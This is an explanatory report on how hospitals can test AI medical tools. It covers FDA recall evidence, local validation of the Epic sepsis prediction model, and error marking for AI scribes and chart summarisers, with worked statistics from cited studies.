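*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This is a share of recalls rather than devices, and some devices had many recalls. About 3.4% of all the devices had their first recall within a year. A recall can also be a correction, as with TruDi, where hospitals kept the system and installed new software.

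Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. A later study by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, offers a partial check. It analysed the 903 devices on the 2024 list, 43 of which had been recalled.

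| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Unclear whether there was a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one. But devices that included hardware were nearly six times as likely to be recalled as software alone, and Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for that. The gap narrowed when Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other characteristics. For a typical device with both software and hardware, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

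A missing study is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but it is weak evidence that skipping the study caused the recall. A clean recall record does not prove that software is accurate either. If software misses one tumour in five, the maker may never hear about it, because each hospital sees only a few of the misses and may not connect them.

### What a buyer can take from clearance

A hospital should read the FDA's public summary for a cleared product to check which disease and patients the FDA cleared it for, which predicate the maker chose, and whether anyone tested the device on patients' data. A clearance for use in adults does not cover use in children. If the hospital's intended use matches the cleared use, the hospital can reasonably infer that the FDA reviewed the product for that purpose and found it as safe and effective as its predicate.

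The hospital still needs to test the tool's sensitivity and positive predictive value on its own scanners, using the version it will install. It also needs to check whether staff act correctly on the output, which a test on stored scans cannot show. For an AI scribe or an exempt risk score, there may be no regulator's review to read, and the hospital's test may be the first by anyone outside the company.

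## Testing a prediction model on the hospital's own patients

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the US. Treatment works best early, when the signs are still vague, so many hospitals use software that tries to warn staff of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in healthcare. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model uses the patient's chart to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and it can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

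A hospital that wants to test such a model on its own patients can work through seven steps:

1. Decide which patients the model will score, who will receive the alerts and what that person will do.
2. Agree with clinicians on what counts as a case and when it begins.
3. Run the model in silent mode.
4. Choose a cut-off.
5. Count the alerts that staff would have received.
6. Check the results for different groups of patients.
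7. Find out whether clinicians already suspected the condition when the alert would have appeared.

Researchers have tested both versions of the Epic model using most of these steps. Version 1 did badly, largely because of problems that the second and seventh steps can reveal.

### How version 1 came to look accurate

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The company had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre and got an AUROC of 0.63.

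At a cut-off of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, missing 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases. It flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients, and 12% of those it flagged had sepsis (a PPV of 12%). The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Counting repeat alerts, *Transforming sepsis management* puts the workload at about 109 alerts per true case.

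Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two groups defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Epic had therefore built a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

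Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, an alert appears at 12:20, and at 1 p.m. the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who measures from the alert to the formal onset will credit the model with 40 minutes of warning, although the doctor had already begun treatment.

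In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much including later scores affected the results in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They calculated the results three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
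| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before clinicians began testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can show organs are short of oxygen) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Without the scores that came after those orders, the model did no better than guessing.

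Clinicians' orders probably explain only part of the drop, though. Prediction is harder for any model early in a stay, when the chart contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they removed the later scores. Epic's fell by 0.15 and the simple model's by 0.09, so perhaps the smaller part of Epic's loss came from relying on what clinicians had already done.

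Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and a hospital can refit it to local data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Deciding the use and defining a case

A model's measured accuracy can depend a lot on which patients the hospital includes. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US, and got an AUROC of 0.89. But 68% of those encounters were patients the emergency department sent home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. A model can fairly easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Among patients the emergency department admitted, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that wants alerts for admitted patients should plan around the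 lower figure.

Performance also depends on where in the hospital the patient is. When Dutta and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care is very ill, so the model has less to distinguish them by.

The hospital then has to define sepsis so that a computer can identify cases in thousands of charts. Dutta and colleagues tried three common definitions on the same patients and scores.

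| Definition | Main use | What it requires | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | Suspected infection and organ dysfunction | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | Signs of body-wide inflammation and organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | National surveillance | A culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 0.85 |

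The model's AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but a larger share of its alerts are correct under Sepsis-3 because that definition counts more than twice as many encounters as sepsis. At a cut-off that balanced sensitivity and specificity, PPV was 11% under Sepsis-3 and 7% under SEP-1.

Neither result shows which definition a hospital should use, so clinicians have to say which patients they would want to hear about. They should also check the computer's labels against patient charts. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records to confirm that their searches worked. That sample is large enough to catch a broken search, but a hospital would need a larger one to measure how often the label differs from a physician's judgment.

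Studies that use the same definition of sepsis can apply it differently. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) also used Sepsis-3 in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system near Boston, but they measured organ dysfunction with a shorter bedside score than most Sepsis-3 research uses. Small differences between two hospitals' results may therefore not reflect a real difference in how well a model performs.

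### Running the model in silent mode

A hospital could test a model on old records, but these include late results and later corrections that may not have been in the chart when the model would have made its prediction. In silent mode, the model has to use whatever is in the chart at the time. *STEP* (2026) stresses that the hospital should not change the software during the test, so that all the results apply to the same version.

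A model can perform much worse on a hospital's own patients than it did in development. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a model by Kwong and colleagues whose AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in its first silent trial. If the hospital had switched on the alerts straight away, staff would have received scores no better than random ones. The team fixed the problems it found, and the model then reached 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

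Running the model silently also keeps it from influencing its own test. If a live alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the researcher then counts the alert as correct. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of version 2, had this risk because staff at all four health systems saw the model's alerts. The health systems relied on sepsis alerts for patient care and could not turn them off for a study. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch from version 1, so any distortion was probably modest. The Tufts and Mass General Brigham tests avoided the problem by hiding the scores.

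Silent trials have become fairly common. *STEP* cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. But according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no formal guidance on how to run one, and the trials vary widely. A hospital should therefore write down its definition of a case and its main measures before looking at any results, or it may choose whichever ones favour the model.

The trial has to last until enough cases have occurred. If a hospital sees 20 sepsis cases and the model flags 12, its sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. At the Tufts rate of sepsis, 20 cases would take about 600 hospitalisations. Tufts had 1,049 cases, which narrowed the interval to about three percentage points either side of the estimate. Small hospitals may need many months, or partners to pool results with.

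### Choosing a cut-off

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. To compare the four health systems fairly, they found the cut-off that would give a sensitivity of 60% at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
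| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases with no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the results supported the vendor's claim. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own testing, and the four systems found 0.82 to 0.92. Mass General Brigham's results also matched figures from Epic. For example, at 60% sensitivity it found a PPV of 20%, compared with Epic's 14% to 20%. Version 2 also outperformed version 1 at all of Wong's four health systems, where version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84.

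Even when the claim was accurate, these hospitals could not use it to decide where to set the cut-off. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. Emory's staff would have received many more false alarms if they had used Michigan's cut-off of 14. The cut-offs differed this much even though all four systems had refitted the model to local data.

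Differences between patients probably explain some of the variation. The model did worse at Michigan and Oregon, where the study covered only large referral centres with complicated cases and long stays, and better where more sepsis began in the emergency department. Version 1 showed a similar pattern, doing worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Other companies' and universities' models vary too. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, pooled 34 studies and got an average AUROC of 0.91, but estimated that a comparable model in a new setting could score anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98.

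Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available yet, because those scores are unstable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining 70%, so the model gave a reliable early warning for about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases. At Emory, where fewer patients were missing a blood count, the equivalent figure is 54%. A hospital can learn in advance how often first-hour scores will be unreliable by checking how quickly its laboratory returns blood counts.

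Formulas for choosing a cut-off do not take staffing into account. Dutta and colleagues used a common one, which finds the best balance between sensitivity and specificity, and got a cut-off of 9. Sensitivity was 82%, but the model flagged 21% of all encounters, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals. Fewer than 30 of those 250 involved sepsis. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the same formula gave a cut-off of 18, and the model still flagged 36% of them.

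It makes more sense to start from what staff will do with an alert. If a nurse takes a quick look at the patient, a hospital may accept many false alarms to catch one more case. If the alert leads straight to antibiotics, false alarms are more harmful and it should accept far fewer. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of about 60% might be a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. Version 2's PPV was below 50% at every cut-off at Mass General Brigham, so a hospital that insisted on 60% would have to reject the model or add another check before treatment.

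### Counting the alerts at Tufts

Tuttle and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 31,951 hospitalisations between August 16 and October 31, 2024. Tufts had not refitted the model to its own patients, and used a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 hospitalisations (3.3%). The model's sensitivity was 62% and its specificity was 87.6%. A hospital can use these figures to calculate how many alerts would be false and how many cases the model would miss.

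The model flagged 62% of the 1,049 sepsis cases, or about 650, and missed 399. Its specificity was 87.6%, so it also wrongly flagged 12.4% of the 30,902 hospitalisations without sepsis, or about 3,830.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 3,830 | 4,480 |
| Not flagged | 399 | 27,072 | 27,471 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

PPV is 650 divided by 4,480, or 14.5%, so there were about six false flags for every true one. Sepsis was absent in 98.5% of the hospitalisations that the model did not flag, only slightly higher than the 96.7% for all hospitalisations.

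The test lasted 77 days, so the three hospitals would have had about 58 flagged patients a day, eight of them with sepsis. Checking each patient once for ten minutes would take nurses nearly ten hours a day in total. That may be worthwhile if the eight patients get treated sooner. But the median warning time was only two hours, and for a quarter of the correctly flagged cases it was 45 minutes or less. A nurse who checked alerts once per shift would reach many of these patients after sepsis had begun.

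### Why the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62

The table above shows a patient-level evaluation, which counts each hospitalisation once, however many times the model scored the patient. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC with this method was 0.86.

Staff, however, see alerts as they happen and do not know which patients will develop sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also evaluated the model at the prediction level. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

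For example, a patient's score might rise above 25 at hours 5, 12 and 28 after arrival, with sepsis developing at hour 30. A patient-level evaluation gives the model full credit for the alert at hour 28 and ignores the other two because they fall outside the eight-hour window. A prediction-level evaluation counts those two as false alarms because sepsis did not develop within eight hours of either.

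Differences in length of stay also inflate the patient-level result. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it. Someone who goes home after five hours has few chances to get a high score, so the model can easily rank that person below a patient with sepsis. The hourly method removes much of this advantage by comparing patients who have all been in hospital for the same length of time.

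Other hospitals saw a smaller drop. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for predictions of sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 within eight hours. Both groups studied models refitted to local data. Tufts had the general version, and its hour-by-hour averaging of the results may have been stricter. The 0.62 therefore shows how large the drop can be, but it isn't a reliable estimate for other hospitals.

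The two kinds of evaluation suit different uses. A hospital that wants to put patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay needs to know whether the model eventually identifies the right people. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate four to eight alerts for each true one if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted as a success. The prediction-level result is more relevant if an alert is supposed to bring someone to the bedside now. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each true one when only sepsis within 12 hours counted, and 24 to 69 when the window was four hours.

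### Silencing repeat alerts

A patient whose score stays above the cut-off could set off an alert every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts. They simulated a rule that blocked further alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

Tuttle and colleagues also simulated silencing the software for eight hours after each alert, and the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alarm, and that the silence covers the hours when a warning would help. For example, an alert at hour 3 might send a nurse to a patient who looks well. If the patient's score rises again at hour 8 and sepsis begins at hour 10, the software cannot send another alert until hour 11.

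These findings are compatible, because Wong and colleagues looked at workload and Tuttle and colleagues looked at how well the remaining alerts identified patients. It is less clear how much harm muting repeat alerts would do in practice. Losing the second alert may not matter much if the first leads to repeated checks over the next eight hours, but it could matter a great deal if the nurse dismisses the first and moves on.

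A hospital can test this by applying the proposed rule to the scores it has already collected in silent mode and counting how many sepsis patients would have had no alert in the last few hours before onset. It can then try a four-hour silence, or a rule that still allows an alert when the score rises sharply. The hospital should do this before going live, since a setting that seems to affect only convenience can undo much of the model's accuracy.

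### Checking different groups of patients

Tuttle and colleagues found similar results for men and women and across racial groups, but large differences by age.

| Age | Hospitalisations | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 |

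The model had its highest AUROC in the youngest patients, but it missed 35 of their 54 sepsis cases because their scores rarely reached 25, the threshold for a flag. Among patients over 69, it wrongly flagged almost a third of those without sepsis. This age group made up a quarter of hospitalisations but about 60% of all false flags.

A higher cut-off for older patients would spare staff many false alarms, but it would also miss some sepsis cases in the group that had more than half of them. A lower cut-off for younger patients would catch more cases and add few false alarms, since the model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of these patients. With only 54 cases, the hospital would want more data before choosing the cut-off.

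Wong and colleagues also compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group. Such comparisons can miss a disparity, because under Sepsis-3 a patient counts as a case only if clinicians ordered a culture and antibiotics. If clinicians tend to overlook sepsis in one group, the overlooked cases aren't counted, and the model can appear to work equally well for everyone.

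### Did clinicians already suspect sepsis?

The final step repeats the test that version 1 failed. Wong and colleagues moved the cutoff for predictions from the time the patient met the sepsis criteria to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, if that came earlier. Version 2's AUROC dropped only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. For correctly flagged patients, the median lead time before the clinicians' first order was 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system.

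At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition when they kept only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test. They concluded that performance before clinical recognition had not significantly degraded, which seems a little generous given the lactate result.

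*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why that result is hard to interpret. An order is only a stand-in for a clinician's suspicion. Some hospitals run certain tests routinely, so an order may not mean that anyone suspects sepsis. A nurse may also be worried long before anyone orders a test, and may take the patient's temperature more often as a result. Removing the later scores also changes which patients remain in the comparison and how common sepsis is among them, so the drop in AUROC does not cleanly measure how much the model relied on clinicians.

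Yang and colleagues advise hospitals to choose the stand-ins before seeing the results and to repeat the analysis with several of them. Such care is needed because staff behaviour is very informative. They cite research on about 42.9 million hospitalisations. Models that used only administrative data and records of staff activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full chart. A hospital could therefore buy a model that is highly accurate mainly because the hospital's own staff are good at spotting sick patients.

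### Whether patients do better

None of these three studies of version 2 measured whether the alerts helped patients. Wong and colleagues did not design theirs to examine deaths or other outcomes, and the scores at Tufts and Mass General Brigham could not have changed anyone's treatment because staff never saw them. Finding sepsis that clinicians would have missed altogether is arguably the most valuable thing a sepsis model could do, but the studies cannot show whether this model does it, because all three used definitions that would exclude many untreated cases.

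Even a timely and correct alert helps only if someone sees it, believes it and treats the patient sooner. *AI as an intervention* recommends prospective trials, ideally randomised, to find out whether a model improves outcomes.

The evidence from version 1 is limited and mixed. Dutta and colleagues point to only one study suggesting that either version improved outcomes. In that study, Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. But they identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that is paying more attention to sepsis will also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital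 used the model.

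## Testing tools that write notes and summaries

To test an AI scribe, someone has to compare its notes with what the doctor and patient said. A hospital can score a sepsis model by checking whether each flagged patient developed sepsis, but it can't check a scribe's note against a single correct version, because two good doctors would write up the same consultation differently and both notes could be right.

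A reviewer who reads only the note will miss many errors. If a note doesn't mention allergies, the reviewer can't tell whether the doctor never asked or the software left out the answer. Invented details can look like careful record-keeping. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on the same consultations. When one patient said the pain "started yesterday", a scribe wrote "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". Another patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and the scribe listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

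Some errors come from words the doctor did say. In one consultation the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and immediately corrected this, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One scribe recorded "Thumb spica applied", and a second scribe made the same mistake. A tester who searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find it and might pass the note. The tester would have to read the whole exchange to see that the patient never got that splint.

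### Choosing consultations and keeping the source

A hospital needs a random sample of ordinary consultations to estimate how often the tool makes errors, and a separate set of hard ones to find out where it fails. If testers mix the two, the measured error rate depends on how many hard cases they added. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of UK general practitioners (GPs), errors were most frequent in consultations with several people in the room (38%), complex histories (35%) and encounters not in English (31%). The errors Fox and colleagues found suggest that the hard set should also include telephone calls, inaudible answers, tests planned for later and doctors who change their minds.

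Scripted cases are useful but can't replace recorded ones. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios with deliberate traps, and 18% of the resulting notes contained a confirmed error. For notes made from recordings of real UK clinicians talking to actors, the figure was 43%. Ordinary conversation apparently causes scribes to make errors that people writing test cases don't anticipate.

A very small test can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of government-recommended scribes on two simulated conversations and found incorrect, incomplete and invented information. Comparing products requires a much larger test. When Fox and colleagues looked at only 115 of their notes, 28% had an error, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21%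 to 37%. A test of that size could not distinguish between two products whose true error rates were ten percentage points apart.

The hospital also has to keep the recording. The scribe's own transcript is a poor substitute, because if the software transcribes a drug name incorrectly, the same error will appear in both the transcript and the note. For a tool that summarises charts, testers need a copy of the chart as it stood when the tool ran and the exact text the tool produced.

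Patients' consent affects which recordings a hospital can use. In a poll reported in Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), 48% of adults were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 23% were comfortable with one when discussing domestic abuse. A sample of volunteers will therefore probably contain few sensitive consultations, and the hospital may need actors to simulate them.

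### Marking the errors

Asgari and colleagues used a marking method that a hospital could copy. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked the unsupported ones as hallucinations. They also checked every sentence of the transcript and marked an omission wherever something clinically relevant was missing from the note. A clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements. As the team grew, new doctors had to take a short course and pass a test before marking notes.

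Markers also need rules for wrong details and misplaced facts. In one of the consultations Fox and colleagues used, the doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. Some studies would call this a hallucination and others an inaccuracy. If an allergy appears in the patient's history but not in the allergy list, one marker may accept it while another counts an omission, because a doctor about to prescribe would look at the list.

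The next step is to grade how much harm each error could do. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They then rated major errors by their frequency and their worst likely consequence, from minor upset to multiple deaths. Their "low" frequency band includes errors found in up to 10% of notes, which is lenient for a busy hospital. At a hospital producing 1,000 notes a day, an error in 5% of them would affect 50 notes a day and still be rated low frequency.

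Average harm scores can also hide the worst cases. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of its summaries and omissions in 47%, and only a third had no errors. The average harm score was 0.57 out of 7, but three errors in the study scored 4 or more, which means they could cause permanent harm. A hospital should count such errors separately and read each one.

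### Measuring agreement between markers

Two markers can appear to agree almost perfectly while finding different errors. Suppose two doctors each mark 20 of 1,000 sentences as wrong, and only 10 of those are the same sentences. They agree on 98% of all sentences, but if each had marked 20 at random they would still have agreed on about 96%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

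Here it is (0.98 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96), or about 0.5, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both doctors missed. Each found half of the other's 20, so each probably catches about half of all the errors. That puts the total at roughly 40, of which the pair found 30 and missed 10. The estimate depends on every mark being correct and all errors being equally easy to spot. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, the pair missed more than 10.

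Reviewers often disagree with one another. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa. Overall quality ratings have the same problem. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommends a nine-item questionnaire, PDQI-9, in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for getting people's views on discharge summaries. But when researchers had 220 emergency department notes rated twice on that scale, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.07. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer version built for AI-written summaries. Even a reliable quality score would not measure how many patients have a wrong drug in their notes, so a hospital still has to count errors.

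### From a rate per sentence to a rate per note

Asgari and colleagues worked for Tortus AI, which was developing its own note-writing product. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, write 450 notes, mostly from recordings of clinicians with actors as patients. The doctors marked 191 of 12,999 sentences as hallucinations, or 1.47%. A hospital can convert this into a rate per note in three steps:

1. Each note had 12,999 / 450 ≈ 29 sentences.
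2. If errors fall at random, the chance that a note has none is (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.65.
3. About 35% of notes would therefore contain at least one hallucination.

If one sentence in 68 contains a hallucination, roughly one note in three would therefore contain at least one. The true share could be as high as 42% if every hallucination were in a different note, or much lower if they cluster. With three in each affected note, for example, the share would be only 14%.

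The same calculation gives very different results for omissions.

| Error | Number in 450 notes | Average per note | Notes affected if errors fall at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Major hallucinations | 84 | 0.19 | 17% |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.8 | 98% |
| Major omissions | 286 | 0.64 | 47% |

Asgari and colleagues found nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the published omission rate, 3.45%, was only a little over twice the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which are nearly four times as long. They concluded that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, because 44% of them were major compared with 17% of omissions. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that the notes had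 more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

The 1.47% hallucination rate combines 18 experiments, so it does not describe any one product. One version, which had GPT-4 list the facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. One of the best versions had two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. By the rule of three, finding no major omissions in 25 notes shows only that the true share of notes with one is probably below about 12%. The company had also refined its instructions to the model over several rounds on the same kind of mock consultation, so a new clinic's patients would be a harder test.

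### One note in three

Fox and colleagues tested products that clinics were using in the summer of 2026. They ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three unnamed scribes and got 565 notes. An AI model searched each note once for each of 11 known types of error, and once more for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to check. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31% of all the notes.

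Several searches could report the same mistake, so the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The five largest groups were:

| Error | Findings | Scribes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines wrong or missing | 111 | All three | Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | All three | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
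| Stated diagnosis left out | 53 | One | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave only the advice |
| Vague time turned into a date | 44 | Two | "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date |
| Examination that never happened | 42 | Two | A telephone consultation produced physical examination findings |

In one case, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording, and the scribe invented an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

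None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, 25% of notes still had an error. The three products ranged from 21% to 42%, but this is not a fair ranking because one product received written transcripts and the others received audio.

Two doctors, one of them an author, checked a sample of the findings without knowing which ones the AI models had confirmed. They upheld 32 of 33. They also judged all 13 errors they saw that the models had rejected to be genuine, so either the models were too strict or the doctors tended to agree with any flagged error. The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in hospitals testing their scribes. However, they published every finding with evidence from the transcripts, along with the instructions they gave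 the models, so others can repeat the test.

### Two tests in working hospitals

Stanford Health Care tested MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. According to an abstract also titled *MedAgentBrief*, the main outcome was the potential for harm as reported by physicians. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that 11 hospital physicians took part over ten weeks.

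TechTarget reported that the tool wrote 1,274 daily summaries covering 384 discharges, and that physicians used its text in 57% of their final documents. They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated 88% as having no potential for harm. One summary seemed likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators reviewed it and found no risk.

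These physicians knew the patients, which helps in spotting omissions. But physicians giving feedback during a working day are unlikely to check every line against the chart, so the reported error rates are probably too low. The sample is also too small to rule out rare but dangerous errors.

Mount Sinai researchers tested a different tool, Epic's IP Insights, which summarises charts inside the health record. Their August 2026 preprint covers 706 summaries from a seven-hospital system, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). An automatic detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 facts and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations. On average, each summary contained about 60 facts, of which about seven were flagged.

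The detector agreed with physicians on 97% of facts, but the comparison covered only 295 facts from five summaries. The detector flags only 12% of facts, so if every disagreement was a false alarm, about a quarter of its flags would be wrong. If the disagreements were all errors it missed, the true hallucination rate would be nearer 15%.

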